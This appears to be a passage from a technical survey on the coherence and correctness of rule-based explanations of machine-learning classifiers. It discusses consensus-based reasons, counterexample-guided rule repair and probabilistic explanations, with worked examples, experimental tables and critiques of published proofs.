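The algorithm merges the two closest boxes of the same class by replacing them with one box that encloses both. If the new box overlaps any other box in the collection, the algorithm undoes the merge. It continues until no more boxes can be merged.

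If two observations have the same values on the selected features but different classes, no boxes on those features can separate them. CoBoT then allows one more feature per rule and rebuilds everything from the stored observations. If this still fails with all the important features included, the people who maintain the record have to change its contents.

The resulting boxes agree with the black box on every recorded observation. Boxes in the same collection never overlap, and no box extends beyond the values observed. In a test, a neural network sorted abalones, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes. After 4,177 observations, CoBoT had 20 boxes in 16 collections. It had needed an update for 187 observations, or 4.5 per cent, and three features per rule were always enough.

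These guarantees do not ensure coherence, because boxes from different collections can overlap, and always do if they have no feature in common. Müller and colleagues regard this as "of no concern" because, according to LIME, the network used different features in the two cases. Each input belongs to only one collection, so CoBoT never has to choose between two boxes. But finding the right collection requires running LIME on the black box for that input. The full rule is "if the values lie in these ranges and LIME ranks these features highest, the class is *c*", and rules in this form don't conflict. A reader who sees only the ranges cannot check the condition on LIME's ranking, and may apply two boxes of different classes to the same abalone.

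### Rules consistent with past data

Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use the term "globally consistent", which suggests a stronger guarantee, for rules that explain single predictions. They tested their method on credit-risk models trained on data from the American credit-scoring company FICO. *Explaining with Greater Support*, a 2023 paper on a related method, quotes one of the rules: for all 594 people with an external risk estimate of at most 63 and an average file age figure of at most 48, the model predicted default.

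The number 594 is the rule's *support*, meaning how many people in the dataset meet its conditions. The method searches for the rule with either the fewest conditions or the most support. Rudin and Shaposhnik treat the search as a set cover problem. Each condition that the applicant meets rules out some of the people with the opposite prediction, and the aim is to rule out all of them with as few conditions as possible. The method works for any model and takes seconds on the FICO data.

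In their abstract, Rudin and Shaposhnik use "consistent" to mean consistent with the model's predictions on past data. A rule is consistent if no one in the dataset is a counterexample to it. For features with finitely many values, this is the definition of a sample-based reason, apart from the use of thresholds such as "at most 63". "Global" means that the rule must fit the whole dataset, though not necessarily the whole feature space, whereas LIME's models have to fit only near one instance.

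Globally consistent rules can therefore conflict. In the hiking table, "no vacation" and "no meeting" are both globally consistent, yet they conflict. A method that always returns a rule with the fewest conditions explains every prediction and includes no superfluous conditions. By the impossibility theorem, its rules must therefore conflict on some datasets, so it cannot also be coherent. High support doesn't prevent conflicts either. A rule for repayment that mentioned neither of the two features in the FICO example would conflict with the rule in that example, even if no one in the data met the conditions of both.

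Despite their name, these rules are worded as statements about past applicants. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an earlier paper on the FICO data, calls them summaries of a model's general trends rather than explanations. A statement about 594 past applicants stays true whatever the model predicts for the next one, and two such statements cannot contradict each other. Contradictions arise when a lender or an applicant applies them to people outside the dataset.

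### Coherence after rounding

All the definitions of coherence so far assume that each combination of feature values has one class. Dividing continuous quantities into ranges can break this assumption. *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors* (Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose inputs and outputs are degrees of truth between 0 and 1. To explain such a model in logical formulas, one rounds every number to 0 or 1.

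Their example is the function *f*(*x*, *y*) = min(1, *x* + *y*), a graded version of "or". It returns 0.4 for the input (0.2, 0.2) and 0.6 for (0.2, 0.4). Both inputs round to (0, 0), so both get the explanation "neither *x* nor *y*", but their outputs round to opposite answers, 0 and 1.

They call a function coherent at an input if rounding the input first doesn't change the rounded output. If δ stands for rounding, the condition is

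δ(*f*(*x*)) = δ(*f*(δ(*x*))).

A function that meets this condition everywhere gives the same rounded answer to all inputs that round to the same combination. The rounded inputs and outputs then define an ordinary classifier with yes-or-no features, and its sufficient reasons cannot conflict. Coherence here is a property of the model and the rounding rule, rather than of the explainer as in the other literature discussed. This property makes coherent explanations possible, but a method that works from a sample of the rounded inputs can still produce conflicting ones.

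The researchers also want to explain a model's parts separately, for example layer by layer in a neural network, and then combine the explanations. Rounding between the parts can make the combined explanation wrong. Suppose one part turns every input below 0.5 into 0.2 and every other input into 1, and the next part leaves 0 unchanged and turns everything above 0 into 1. For an input of 0, the whole model returns 1. But the explanation of the first part rounds 0.2 down to 0, so the combined explanation returns 0.

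This cannot happen for functions that are coherent everywhere. Fioravanti and colleagues prove it using category theory, a branch of mathematics about functions and how they combine. Their *explaining functor* translates each coherent function into a logical one, and translating a combination of functions gives the same result as combining their translations.

Other functions must be repaired before the functor applies to them. One repair adds an input that supplies the answer wherever rounding would change it. Another replaces the output at those points with the output of a coherent function. But the researchers prove that if a repair makes every function coherent and leaves coherent ones unchanged, repairing a combined function sometimes gives a different result from combining the repaired parts. They restore the guarantee by always repairing the parts before combining them, so the guarantee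 applies to the repaired model and not to the original.

Two experiments with artificial data test the approach. Each uses a small neural network that returns formulas along with its predictions, 1,000 training points with two inputs, and 1,000 test points concentrated where errors are most likely.

| Target function | Accuracy on test points (%) | Points where the network is coherent (%) | Fidelity of the formulas (%) |
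|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of the rounded inputs | 95.5 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Graded "or" | 88.4 | 67.1 | 67.1 for class 0, 75.7 for class 1 |
| Graded "or", after the repair | – | – | 83.8 |

The exclusive-or of rounded inputs is coherent by construction, and training also penalised incoherence, but the network still failed the coherence condition at about 5 per cent of the test points. The theorem requires coherence at every input, and the experiment tested it only on samples, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to this network either.

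The repair of the graded "or" adds a yes-or-no feature, *nc*, that marks inputs where rounding changes the answer. The formula for class 1 becomes "*x* or *nc*". For the target function, every marked input belongs to class 1, so at these points the explanation does little more than restate the answer. The rounded values of *x* and *y* don't determine whether an input is marked. The formula also leaves out *y*, so it is wrong at (0.1, 0.9). The correct class there is 1 and rounding doesn't change it, so *nc* is 0. Because *x* also rounds to 0, the formula gives class 0.

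*Categorical Explaining Functors* (2025), another version of the paper, states in its abstract that the method guarantees coherent and accurate explanations. The theorems support this for functions that are coherent everywhere, because the logical translation then reproduces every rounded answer. For any other model, the translation accurately describes the repaired function, which can differ from the model at exactly the inputs where rounding caused the incoherence.

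## Explanations that no new data can overturn

If a coherent explanation covers only instances in the sample, it requires no guesses about other instances. The irrefutable reasons in the hiking example happened to meet this condition, and Mencía and colleagues (2026) accept only reasons that do. Such a reason is true of every classifier that agrees with the sample, so no later observation can refute it.

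### The consensus rule

The method derives reasons with the *consensus* rule, which logicians have used since the 1930s. Suppose an auditor of the college admission classifier knows two sufficient reasons for admission, "passed the exam and has high grades" and "passed the exam, has work experience and does not have high grades". Anyone who passed the exam and has work experience meets one of these reasons, whether or not their grades are high. The rule therefore drops the grades and joins the remaining conditions, which gives a third sufficient reason, "passed the exam and has work experience".

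Mencía and colleagues extend the rule to features with any finite number of values. Suppose a feature has the values *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ, and for each value *v*ⱼ there is a set *G*ⱼ of values of other features such that *v*ⱼ and *G*ⱼ together suffice for class *c*. Then the union of *G*₁, …, *G*ₖ also suffices for *c*, because every instance has one of the *k* values. The union must not give any feature two values, since no instance would then match it.

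The starting reasons are the sampled instances of class *c*, each with all its feature values. A reason is *consensus-based* if it is one of these or can be derived from them by applying the rule any number of times.

The paper's example has three yes-or-no features and six sampled instances. The instances (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are missing.

| Instance | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | Class |
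|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Instances 1 and 2 differ only in the third feature, so the rule drops it and gives "first feature = 0 and second feature = 0" as a reason for class 0. Combining instances 1 and 4 gives "second feature = 0 and third feature = 0", and combining 2 and 3 gives "first feature = 0 and third feature = 1". The last two reasons have opposite conditions on the third feature, so they can be combined too, but this only gives the first reason again. Class 0 therefore has seven consensus-based reasons: the four complete instances and three shorter ones. Class 1 has only its two complete instances. They differ in two features, so dropping either feature would leave contradictory conditions on the other.

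For instance 1, the minimal sample-based reasons are "first feature = 0" and "second feature = 0 and third feature = 0". Only the second is consensus-based. The first conflicts with "second feature = 1 and third feature = 0", a minimal sample-based reason for the class of instance 6, because both apply to the missing instance (0, 1, 0). The consensus-based alternative to the first, "first feature = 0 and second feature = 0", also requires the second feature to be 0, so it does not apply to that instance.

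### Which reasons the rule can reach

By the main lemma, a sample-based reason for class *c* is consensus-based exactly when the sample includes every instance in the feature space that contains the reason, and all of these instances have class *c*.

The proof of one direction follows the derivation step by step. A complete instance covers only itself. If the rule combines reasons that cover only sampled instances of class *c*, its conclusion also covers only such instances, because any instance that satisfies the conclusion satisfies one of the premises. The published proof equates the instances covered by the conclusion with those covered by the premises, which is not generally true. In the example, the last application of the rule combines two reasons that together cover four instances, but the conclusion covers only two of them. However, the proof needs only the weaker claim that the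 conclusion covers no instances beyond those the premises cover.

Conversely, suppose that every instance containing *E* is in the sample and has class *c*. If *E* leaves out one feature, adding each of that feature's values in turn gives complete sampled instances of class *c*, which the rule joins into *E*. If *E* leaves out two features, adding each value of one of them gives sets that leave out only the other. The rule produces each of these sets, as in the one-feature case, and then joins them into *E*. The same step works for any number of missing features.

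The lemma implies that every consensus-based reason is true over the whole feature space, because the sample already contains every instance that could be a counterexample, and none is. Since true reasons never conflict, consensus-based reasons are coherent. The lemma also implies that they are monotonic. A larger sample still contains all the instances a reason covers, so the reason remains consensus-based.

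No other sample-based reason has these guarantees. If a reason covers an instance missing from the sample, the classifier may give that instance another class, and adding it to the sample would then refute the reason. A sample-based reason is therefore certain to survive new data, and certain to be true, if and only if it is consensus-based.

Consensus-based reasons are also irrefutable in the sense of Amgoud and colleagues. If a rival reason covered an instance that one of them covers, that instance would be in the sample and would be a counterexample to the rival. Irrefutable reasons are not always consensus-based, because they can cover instances outside the sample and be false there.

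Of the ten properties, an explainer that returns all consensus-based reasons has feasibility, validity, success, coherence and monotonicity. It lacks irreducibility because it keeps a value if dropping it would make the reason cover an unobserved instance, even if the sample contains no counterexample. It also lacks counter-monotonicity because new data can complete the evidence for a shorter reason. The longer reason is then still true, but some of its values become superfluous. A user who sees only the shortest reasons may therefore get different explanations over time, but never has to discard one as false.

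The guarantee holds only if the recorded classes are the classifier's own outputs. Mencía and colleagues allow training data as the sample only if the model's output matches the label of every instance. If the model misclassifies a single training instance, a reason that covers that instance can be false of the model. Dividing continuous quantities into ranges can also break the guarantee, because inputs that fall into the same ranges can have different classes.

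### Finding them by counting

The lemma reduces the test for a candidate reason to counting. A candidate is consensus-based exactly when the number of instances it covers equals the number of sampled instances that contain it and have the right class. The first number is the product of the number of possible values of each feature the candidate leaves out. In the example, "first feature = 0 and second feature = 0" covers two instances, and the sample has both. "First feature = 0" covers four, but the sample has only three. The count takes O(*mn*) time for *m* instances and *n* features.

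Adding values to a consensus-based reason always gives another one, because the longer set covers fewer instances. The usual deletion procedure therefore finds a minimal reason in one pass. Deleting the first feature's value from instance 1 leaves a reason that covers instances 1 and 4, so the procedure keeps that deletion. Deleting either of the other two values as well would require four instances of class 0, which the sample doesn't contain. The procedure runs *n* tests and takes O(*mn*²) time in total.

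Listing all the consensus-based reasons for an instance *x* is also practical, because there are at most *m* of them. If *E* is such a reason, changing every feature of *x* that *E* leaves out gives an instance that still contains *E*, so by the lemma it must be in the sample. This instance agrees with *x* on exactly the features in *E*, so no other reason for *x* can produce it. Each reason therefore has at least one sampled instance of its own, called a *maximal witness*.

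For each possible witness, that is, each sampled instance of the same class as *x*, the algorithm takes the features on which the two agree and applies the counting test to them. In the example, instance 2 agrees with instance 1 on the first two features and instance 4 agrees on the last two, and both sets pass. Instance 3 agrees only on the first feature, which fails. Instance 1 therefore has three consensus-based reasons: the two sets that pass and the complete instance. Testing up to *m* candidates takes O(*m*²*n*) time, and selecting the minimal or the smallest reasons does not increase this order.

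By contrast, finding a smallest ordinary sample-based reason is NP-hard, as Marques-Silva and colleagues proved. The requirement that makes consensus-based reasons long also limits their number. In the earlier sample of sixteen instances with thirty features, the first instance has 32,768 minimal sample-based reasons but only one consensus-based reason, which consists of all thirty of its values because no other sampled instance shares its class.

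### The price in data

Dropping *k* yes-or-no features from an explanation requires a sample that contains all 2ᵏ combinations of their values, each alongside the values that remain. Dropping ten features takes 1,024 instances, and more if any of them has more than two values. With a sample of 1,000 instances and thirty yes-or-no features, at most nine features can be dropped, so every explanation has at least 21 values.

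A random sample does much worse. To drop even one feature, the sample must contain the one instance that differs from *x* only in that feature, and the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains it is about one in a million. If the classifier depends only on the first feature, the one-value reason is true, but the method would return it only after it has been given all 536,870,912 instances that share the value.

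Mencía and colleagues tested the method on the zoo data and two other standard datasets, one on chess and one on cars, treating the recorded classes as a model's outputs. The chess data describes endgame positions, and the task is to predict whether one player wins. The car data gives each car one of four ratings and contains every possible combination of its feature values.

| | Zoo | Chess | Car |
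|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 16 | 36 | 6 |
| Distinct instances | 59 | 3,196 | 1,728 |
| Consensus-based reasons per instance, on average | 3.03 | 11.86 | 24.12 |
| Values in the smallest reason for an instance, on average | 14.98 | 33.68 | 2.10 |
| Values in the smallest reason for any instance | 14 | 31 | 1 |
| Average time per instance (seconds) | 0.0005 | 2.13 | 0.22 |

For 43 of the 59 zoo animals, the method found at least one reason shorter than the complete list of features, but none of these reasons drops more than two features. The shortest reason in the chess data drops five, which requires 32 positions that agree on the other 31 features. The paper cites the chess results as a sign that explanations become more succinct as samples grow, but the average smallest reason keeps about 94 per cent of the features in both datasets.

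The car dataset contains every possible case, so the consensus-based reasons are all the sufficient reasons. About two feature values are enough for a typical decision.

The times are averages, measured with a Python prototype, for listing all the reasons for one instance and running the tests for necessary and relevant features described below. The running time grows with the square of *m*, so each explanation could take more than two days for a sample of a million instances with as many features as the chess data. Finding a single minimal reason does not take quadratic time and remains feasible for samples of that size.

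A second experiment shows more clearly than the chess data how explanations shrink. It used the car data and two artificial datasets, mux6 and corral, which each contain all 64 combinations of six yes-or-no features. The researchers explained a random 5 per cent of the instances, then repeatedly added another 5 per cent of the dataset to the sample and explained the original instances again. The average size of the smallest reason fell steadily on mux6 and corral, although only about three instances from each were explained. On the car data, most of the fall came near the end.

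The number of values per feature is the more likely cause of the late fall. The paper suggests the car data's larger size and dimensionality as possible causes, but all three datasets have six features. In the car data, half the features have three values and half have four, so a two-value reason covers at least 108 instances. Even when 95 per cent of the data is sampled, the chance that the sample includes all of the other 107 is about 0.4 per cent. In either of the smaller datasets, a two-value reason covers 16 instances, and the chance is about 46 per cent. Random sampling also fills such gaps inefficiently, and Mencía and colleagues expect explanations to shrink faster if the added instances are chosen around the one being explained.

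### What long reasons reveal about single features

A reader learns little from a reason with 14 of 16 values alone, but it can help answer questions about individual features. In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) define a feature as *necessary* for a decision if it is in every minimal sufficient reason, and *relevant* if it is in at least one. Greg's admission to college had two minimal sufficient reasons: the exam with his earlier application, and the exam with his work experience. The exam is necessary, the application and the work experience are relevant but not necessary, and his grades are irrelevant.

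A sample can prove some of these facts even if it is far too small to reveal the minimal sufficient reasons themselves. Mencía and colleagues give three tests:

- A feature is not necessary if some consensus-based reason leaves it out. That reason is true, so it contains a minimal sufficient reason without the feature.
- A feature is necessary if a sampled instance of another class differs from the explained one in that feature alone. Any reason without the feature would apply to both instances.
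- A feature is relevant if it is the only one in some consensus-based reason on which a sampled instance of another class differs from the explained one. Every minimal sufficient reason inside the consensus-based one must then use this feature to exclude that instance.

Their example has four yes-or-no features. The instance to explain is (0, 0, 0, 0), with class 0. The other sample instances are (0, 0, 1, 0), with class 0, and (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), both with class 1. The two instances of class 0 differ only in the third feature, so the third is not necessary, and the values of the other three form a consensus-based reason. The first feature is necessary, because changing it alone gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which has class 1. The second feature is relevant, because (0, 1, 1, 0) differs from the explained instance in the second and third features, and only the second is in the consensus-based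 reason. The sample is not enough to determine whether the second is also necessary, whether the third is relevant, or whether the fourth is either.

The next table shows how often the tests succeeded on the three datasets. The row for relevant features leaves out those already proved necessary.

| | Zoo | Chess | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with a feature proved necessary (%) | 6.78 | 32.04 | 75.98 |
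| Decisions with a feature proved not necessary (%) | 72.88 | 93.55 | 99.65 |
| Decisions with a feature proved relevant (%) | 3.39 | 27.60 | 24.02 |
| Features proved necessary per decision, on average | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.66 |
| Features proved not necessary per decision, on average | 1.49 | 3.39 | 4.34 |

With the complete car sample, the tests classified all six features correctly for every decision, as they should. As the car sample grew, the share of features the tests settled rose much more gradually than explanations shrank. One well-placed instance can prove a feature necessary, but a short reason needs a hundred or more instances. On the zoo data, the tests settled fewer than two of the 16 features per decision.

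### Deciding necessity with a few queries

Anyone who can query the classifier can test whether a feature is necessary without waiting for the right instance to appear in a sample. A feature is necessary for the class of *x* exactly when changing only that feature to some other value changes the class. If such a change exists, the altered instance is a counterexample to every reason that omits the feature. If none exists, every instance that differs from *x* only in that feature has the same class as *x*, and the consensus rule combines these instances with *x* into a true reason that omits the feature.

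Checking whether a feature is necessary therefore takes at most one query for each alternative value of that feature. With thirty yes-or-no features, thirty queries are enough to check them all, while confirming a single reason made up of two feature values could take 268 million. In Greg's case, four queries would show that failing the exam is the only single change that leads to rejection.

Mencía and colleagues contrast this efficiency with checking necessity from the model's internal structure, which is NP-hard for many kinds of classifier. The contrast is misleading, because necessity was already known to be easy to check under the same conditions. Huang and colleagues had reduced it to one test, whether all the other features together suffice. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, then proved the same criterion about single changes. They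 concluded that necessity is easy to decide for any model that is quick to evaluate, including neural networks, if its features have few possible values.

Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, whose output never falls when a feature's value rises. For decision trees it takes only polynomial time, and Capdevielle and Cifuentes extend that result to trees with numerical features.

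Numerical features also limit the query method. If a feature can take infinitely many values, no finite number of queries to a black box can prove that it is not necessary, though a single query can prove that it is. Capdevielle and Cifuentes point out that if a model only compares values with thresholds, one check per interval between thresholds is enough. But this requires knowing the thresholds, which users of a black box cannot see.

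### Checking shorter explanations

Mencía and colleagues consider the length of consensus-based reasons necessary for the guarantee. They suggest using the method to verify shorter explanations rather than replace them. For example, one could require a shorter explanation to contain every feature known to be necessary. They have not yet tested this use or compared their explanations with those of other methods in experiments.

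The check is sound because an explanation that omits a necessary feature is false. "Has applied before and has work experience" cannot be a sufficient reason for Greg's admission, since he would have been rejected if he had failed the exam, even with both of these features. But the check cannot find errors in sample-based reasons if it uses only the sample they came from. An instance that proves a feature necessary is a counterexample to every reason without that feature, so a method that tests its reasons on the sample has already rejected them. The check can find errors only in explanations from methods that skip that test, such as LIME, or when new queries supply the evidence.

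New queries can be very effective at exposing false explanations. For the classifier that depends only on the first of thirty features, about 180 sets of six other values looked sufficient in a random sample of 1,000 instances. Changing only the first feature of the explained instance changes its class, so a single query shows that none of these sets is sufficient.

But the check is useless when several features can substitute for one another. Huang and colleagues describe a classifier that returns 1 if at least two of its first three features are 1. When all three are 1, changing any single feature leaves the result at 1, so no feature is necessary. The false explanation "first feature = 1" then passes the check, even though the classifier returns 0 when the first feature is 1 and the second and third are 0.

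## Querying the model and ruling out impossible inputs

Changing one feature at a time misses some false reasons. When two reasons conflict, a better query is any instance that satisfies both, because the model's answer will refute at least one of them.

### Repairing reasons with counterexamples

In the hiking example, "no vacation" implies that a person stays at home and "no meeting" implies a hike. An auditor could test these explanations by querying the model about someone with no vacation, meeting, concert or exhibition. If the model predicts a hike, the "no vacation" explanation is false. It was given for person 1, who differs from the new person only in having a meeting, so every true reason for person 1's decision must mention the meeting. If the model predicts no hike, the "no meeting" explanation is false, and comparing the new person with person 2 shows that every true reason for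 person 2's decision must mention the vacation.

A counterexample thus also shows how to repair the reason it refutes. The repaired reason must include at least one value on which the explained instance and the counterexample differ. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, build an algorithm on this fact. It explains rejections by rules with bounds taken from the applicant's own values, such as "income at most 500", and refines a candidate rule as follows:

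1. Search for inputs that satisfy the rule but that the classifier accepts.
2. For each such input, list the conditions that the applicant meets and the input violates.
3. Find the minimal sets of conditions that include at least one from every list. Adding each set to the rule gives one or more longer rules.
4. Repeat with the longer rules until the search finds no accepted input.

In the example, the rejected applicant is 50, has four open accounts, earns 500 and owes 10,000. The search finds two counterexamples to the candidate rule "age at most 50 and at least four accounts".

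| Age | Accounts | Income | Debt | Conditions it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 900 | 10,000 | at most four accounts; income at most 500 |
| 50 | 4 | 600 | 2,000 | income at most 500; debt at least 10,000 |

The condition "income at most 500" excludes both, as does the pair "at most four accounts" and "debt at least 10,000". If both rules remain after the next search, the algorithm chooses the first because it has fewer conditions.

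Geng and his co-authors tested the idea on artificial classifiers that were themselves rules with two, four, six or eight conditions, using 1,000 classifiers of each size. Both versions of their algorithm recovered the exact rule every time. A variant that checked candidates only on random samples returned false rules for 11 per cent of the classifiers with eight conditions.

### Why the search rarely proves a reason

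A search that finds no counterexample proves a rule only if it has covered every input that satisfies the rule. The Yelp reviews dataset, for example, has 34 features, and a typical explanation uses ten. Even if each of the other 24 had only two possible values, there would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million, inputs to check. Instead of checking them all, the algorithm uses GeCo, a program that searches for small changes that reverse a decision but tries only some of the possible values.

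Geng and colleagues found no false rules from their method on two datasets with decision trees as classifiers. On the two with neural networks, the greedy version returned false rules in 1 and 23 per cent of cases, and the genetic-algorithm version in 9 and 16 per cent. The true rates could be higher, because the final check also used GeCo and could miss the same counterexamples. In the same check, about 87 per cent of Anchors' rules for the adult data were false, as were 97.4 per cent of those from Rudin and Shaposhnik's "globally consistent" method.

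Making explanations coherent takes far fewer queries than making them true. Suppose an explainer gives each of the *m* sampled instances one sample-based reason. Whenever two reasons conflict, the explainer can query an instance that satisfies both, then add to each refuted reason a value that its own instance has and the queried one lacks. Each query lengthens at least one reason, and a reason can have at most *n* values, one per feature, so at most *mn* queries remove all the conflicts. For 1,000 instances with 30 yes-or-no features, that is at most 30,000 queries, whereas confirming a single two-value reason could take 268 million.

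The repaired reasons may still be false wherever no conflict prompted a query. In the exclusive-or example with two sampled instances, the explanations never conflict, so the procedure never queries the model and both explanations remain false.

Random queries can at least put an upper bound on how often a reason fails. If the classifier gives the expected class to all of 1,000 random instances that contain a reason, we can be 95 per cent confident that the reason fails for at most about 0.3 per cent of such instances.

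### How much two nearly sufficient reasons can overlap

Reasons with few exceptions can conflict only on a small share of inputs, provided that one distribution governs both. The first section stated this bound without proof. Let *E* explain class *c* and *E*′ explain a different class *c*′, and suppose each holds with probability at least 1 − *d* among the inputs that contain it. An input that contains both reasons cannot belong to both classes, so it is an exception to at least one of them. The probability of an exception to *E* is at most *d* · P(*E*), where P(*E*) is the probability that an input contains *E*, and the same goes for *E*′. Therefore

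P(*E* and *E*′) ≤ *d* · P(*E*) + *d* · P(*E*′) = *d* · (P(*E*) + P(*E*′)).

With *d* = 0.05 and two reasons that each apply to 0.2 of the inputs, the overlap is at most 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so up to a tenth of the inputs each reason covers could be in conflict. This bound cannot be improved, because the overlap can reach 0.02 when half of it belongs to each class and neither reason has other exceptions.

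The bound becomes useless for large collections of explanations. If two explanations conflict at an input, that input is an exception to at least one of them, so the probability of any conflict is at most the sum of the explanations' exception probabilities. For 100 explanations like the two above, that sum is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and no probability can exceed 1 anyway.

Anchors generally does not meet the condition that both reasons share a distribution. Ribeiro and colleagues define precision over altered copies of the instance being explained. For text, the method replaces words with similar ones but keeps the sentence length, so two reviews of different lengths have no copies in common. For tables, it starts from a shared dataset, fixes the values in the anchor and samples "the rest of the row as a whole". This gives the same distribution as selecting the rows that satisfy the anchor if the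 features are independent, but it can give a very different one otherwise.

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 rows has two binary features. Both are 1 in 38 rows, only the first is 1 in one row, only the second is 1 in another, and both are 0 in the remaining 960. The classifier assigns class 1 to (1, 0) and class 2 to (0, 1). To test "first feature = 1" as an anchor for class 1, the method fixes that value and draws the second feature from all the rows, 96.1 per cent of which have a 0 there. The anchor therefore passes the 95 per cent threshold, and so does "second feature = 1" for class 2. If the bound applied, the two anchors could overlap on at most 0.05 × (0.039 + 0.039), or about four rows in 1,000. They actually overlap on 38 of the 39 rows that each covers.

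### Learning short explanations with a known error

*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* looks for the set of at most *k* feature values with the lowest error *d*. It turns each candidate set into a crude two-class classifier that assigns the explained instance's class to every input with those values and the other class to all other inputs. A constraint solver then finds the set whose classifier makes the fewest mistakes on a random sample.

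The sample can be fairly small. With probability at least 1 − δ, (2/ε²) · (*k* ln *n* + ln(2/δ)) inputs are enough to bring the chosen classifier's mistake rate within ε of the lowest possible. For five values out of thirty features, and ε and δ both equal to 0.05, that is about 16,600 inputs. But finding the best set for a given sample is NP-hard, so the solver ran for at most 60 seconds per explanation in the experiments.

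The paper's main theorem states that the average error of the explanations over random instances is at most this mistake rate. The paper warns that the bound can fail for individual instances, because an error that is rare overall may be common among the few inputs an explanation covers. In fact, the bound can also fail on average, because the proof assumes the explanation uses the same features for every instance. One example is the classifier "and" with four equally likely instances and at most one value per explanation. The lowest possible mistake rate is 1/4 for every instance. The solver can reach this rate by explaining (1, 1) with one value, which has an error of 1/2, and the other three instances with the empty set, which has an error of 1/4. The average error is then 5/16, which exceeds the bound of 1/4.

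A weaker bound holds for every instance. Every exception to an explanation is a mistake by its classifier, so the explanation's error is at most the classifier's mistake rate divided by the share of inputs that the explanation covers. If an explanation specifies five yes-or-no values and covers 1/32 of the inputs, its error can be up to 32 times the mistake rate.

The experiments measured the errors for neural networks trained on 25 datasets. With up to five values per explanation, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.66 and was below 0.2 on 20 datasets. Anchors did worse on all 25, partly because it sometimes returned a rule for the wrong class. On the adult data, the average error was 0.19. If two explanations each have that error and cover equal shares of the inputs, they could conflict on up to 38 per cent of the inputs each covers.

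In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) review how hard it is to find a short explanation of a single decision with a given precision. Even for decision trees, finding one whose length is within a factor of *n*^(1−α) of the shortest is NP-hard for any α above 0. They therefore look for one set *K* of at most *k* features that explains the whole classifier. The error of *K* is the probability that two random inputs with the same values on *K* get different classes.

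If the two classes are coded as −1 and +1, and *a* is the average output among inputs with given values on the features in *K*, then two such inputs differ in class with probability (1 − *a*²)/2. The best set is therefore the one with the highest average *a*². To estimate this average, the algorithm uses a Fourier expansion, which writes the classifier as a sum of terms that each depend on certain features. The average *a*² equals the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that use only features in *K*. The algorithm finds the large coefficients by querying the classifier, discards features with little influence, and tries every small set of the remaining features.

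With probability at least 1 − δ, the result's error is within ε of the lowest possible. The running time is polynomial in *n*, ln(1/δ) and (*ck*/ε)ᵏ, where *c* is the largest number of values any feature has. It grows steeply with *k*, but the power of *n* doesn't depend on *k*.

This approach handles interactions such as exclusive-or, where neither feature helps until the other is known. On larger classifiers of this kind, it found the best set in all 130 runs, while a greedy method that adds one feature at a time found it in 7 of 120. On neural networks for nine real datasets, it found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, and the greedy method did so in 211. A run with five features took between 4 and 41 minutes on the five datasets reported in detail, while the greedy method took less than a second. These runs used a hundredth of the samples the theory requires and a loose ε of 0.35, but every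 result had an error within 0.004 of the lowest.

A shared set of features also makes conflicts easy to detect. If every explanation lists an instance's values on the same features, two explanations are compatible only when they are identical. A conflict then occurs only when two sampled instances share all those values but have different classes, which can be found by checking the sample. But a small set of features may not determine the class. With five features, the lowest possible error on those five datasets was between 0.08 and 0.25.

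### Conflicts at impossible inputs

Koriche and Bounia assume that the features are independent and that each value has a positive probability. Their distribution therefore includes nonexistent animals that both give milk and have feathers. Someone who cares only about real animals can exclude these, which removes the conflict between "gives milk" and "has feathers".

Cooper and Amgoud make this precise with *constraints*, rules that every possible instance obeys. Under constraints, a set of an instance's values is a sufficient reason if every possible instance containing it has the same class. Two reasons conflict only if some possible instance satisfies both. Reasons that hold for all possible instances are coherent in this sense, by the same proof as before.

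Ruling out impossible inputs can shorten the reasons for a decision. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if at least one of two features is 1, and the instance (1, 0) is impossible. Without this constraint, explaining the class of (0, 0) requires both feature values. With it, "second feature = 0" is enough, because the only other instance with that value cannot occur.

However, constraints can also introduce reasons that have nothing to do with how the classifier works. If the classifier in this example looked only at the first feature, "second feature = 0" would still be a sufficient reason for the class of (0, 0), because the constraint forces the first feature to be 0 as well. There can be very many such reasons. For example, a classifier might return the last of thirty yes-or-no features, under a constraint that the last is 1 exactly when at least 15 of the others are. When all thirty are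 1, any 15 of the first 29 features form a minimal reason, which gives more than 77 million minimal reasons in addition to the last feature itself.

To remove them, Cooper and Amgoud keep a reason only if no other sufficient reason for the decision covers every possible instance that it covers, plus at least one more. In the example with thirty features, only "last feature = 1" survives. If several reasons cover exactly the same instances, a further rule keeps only one.

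Comparing how much reasons cover makes them harder to compute. The basic test remains co-NP-complete when impossible instances are excluded, because a possible counterexample is still quick to check. Testing whether any other reason covers more is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class one level higher that contains questions of the form "does every *x* have a suitable *y*?" An algorithm needs at most *n* of these harder tests to find a reason that passes.

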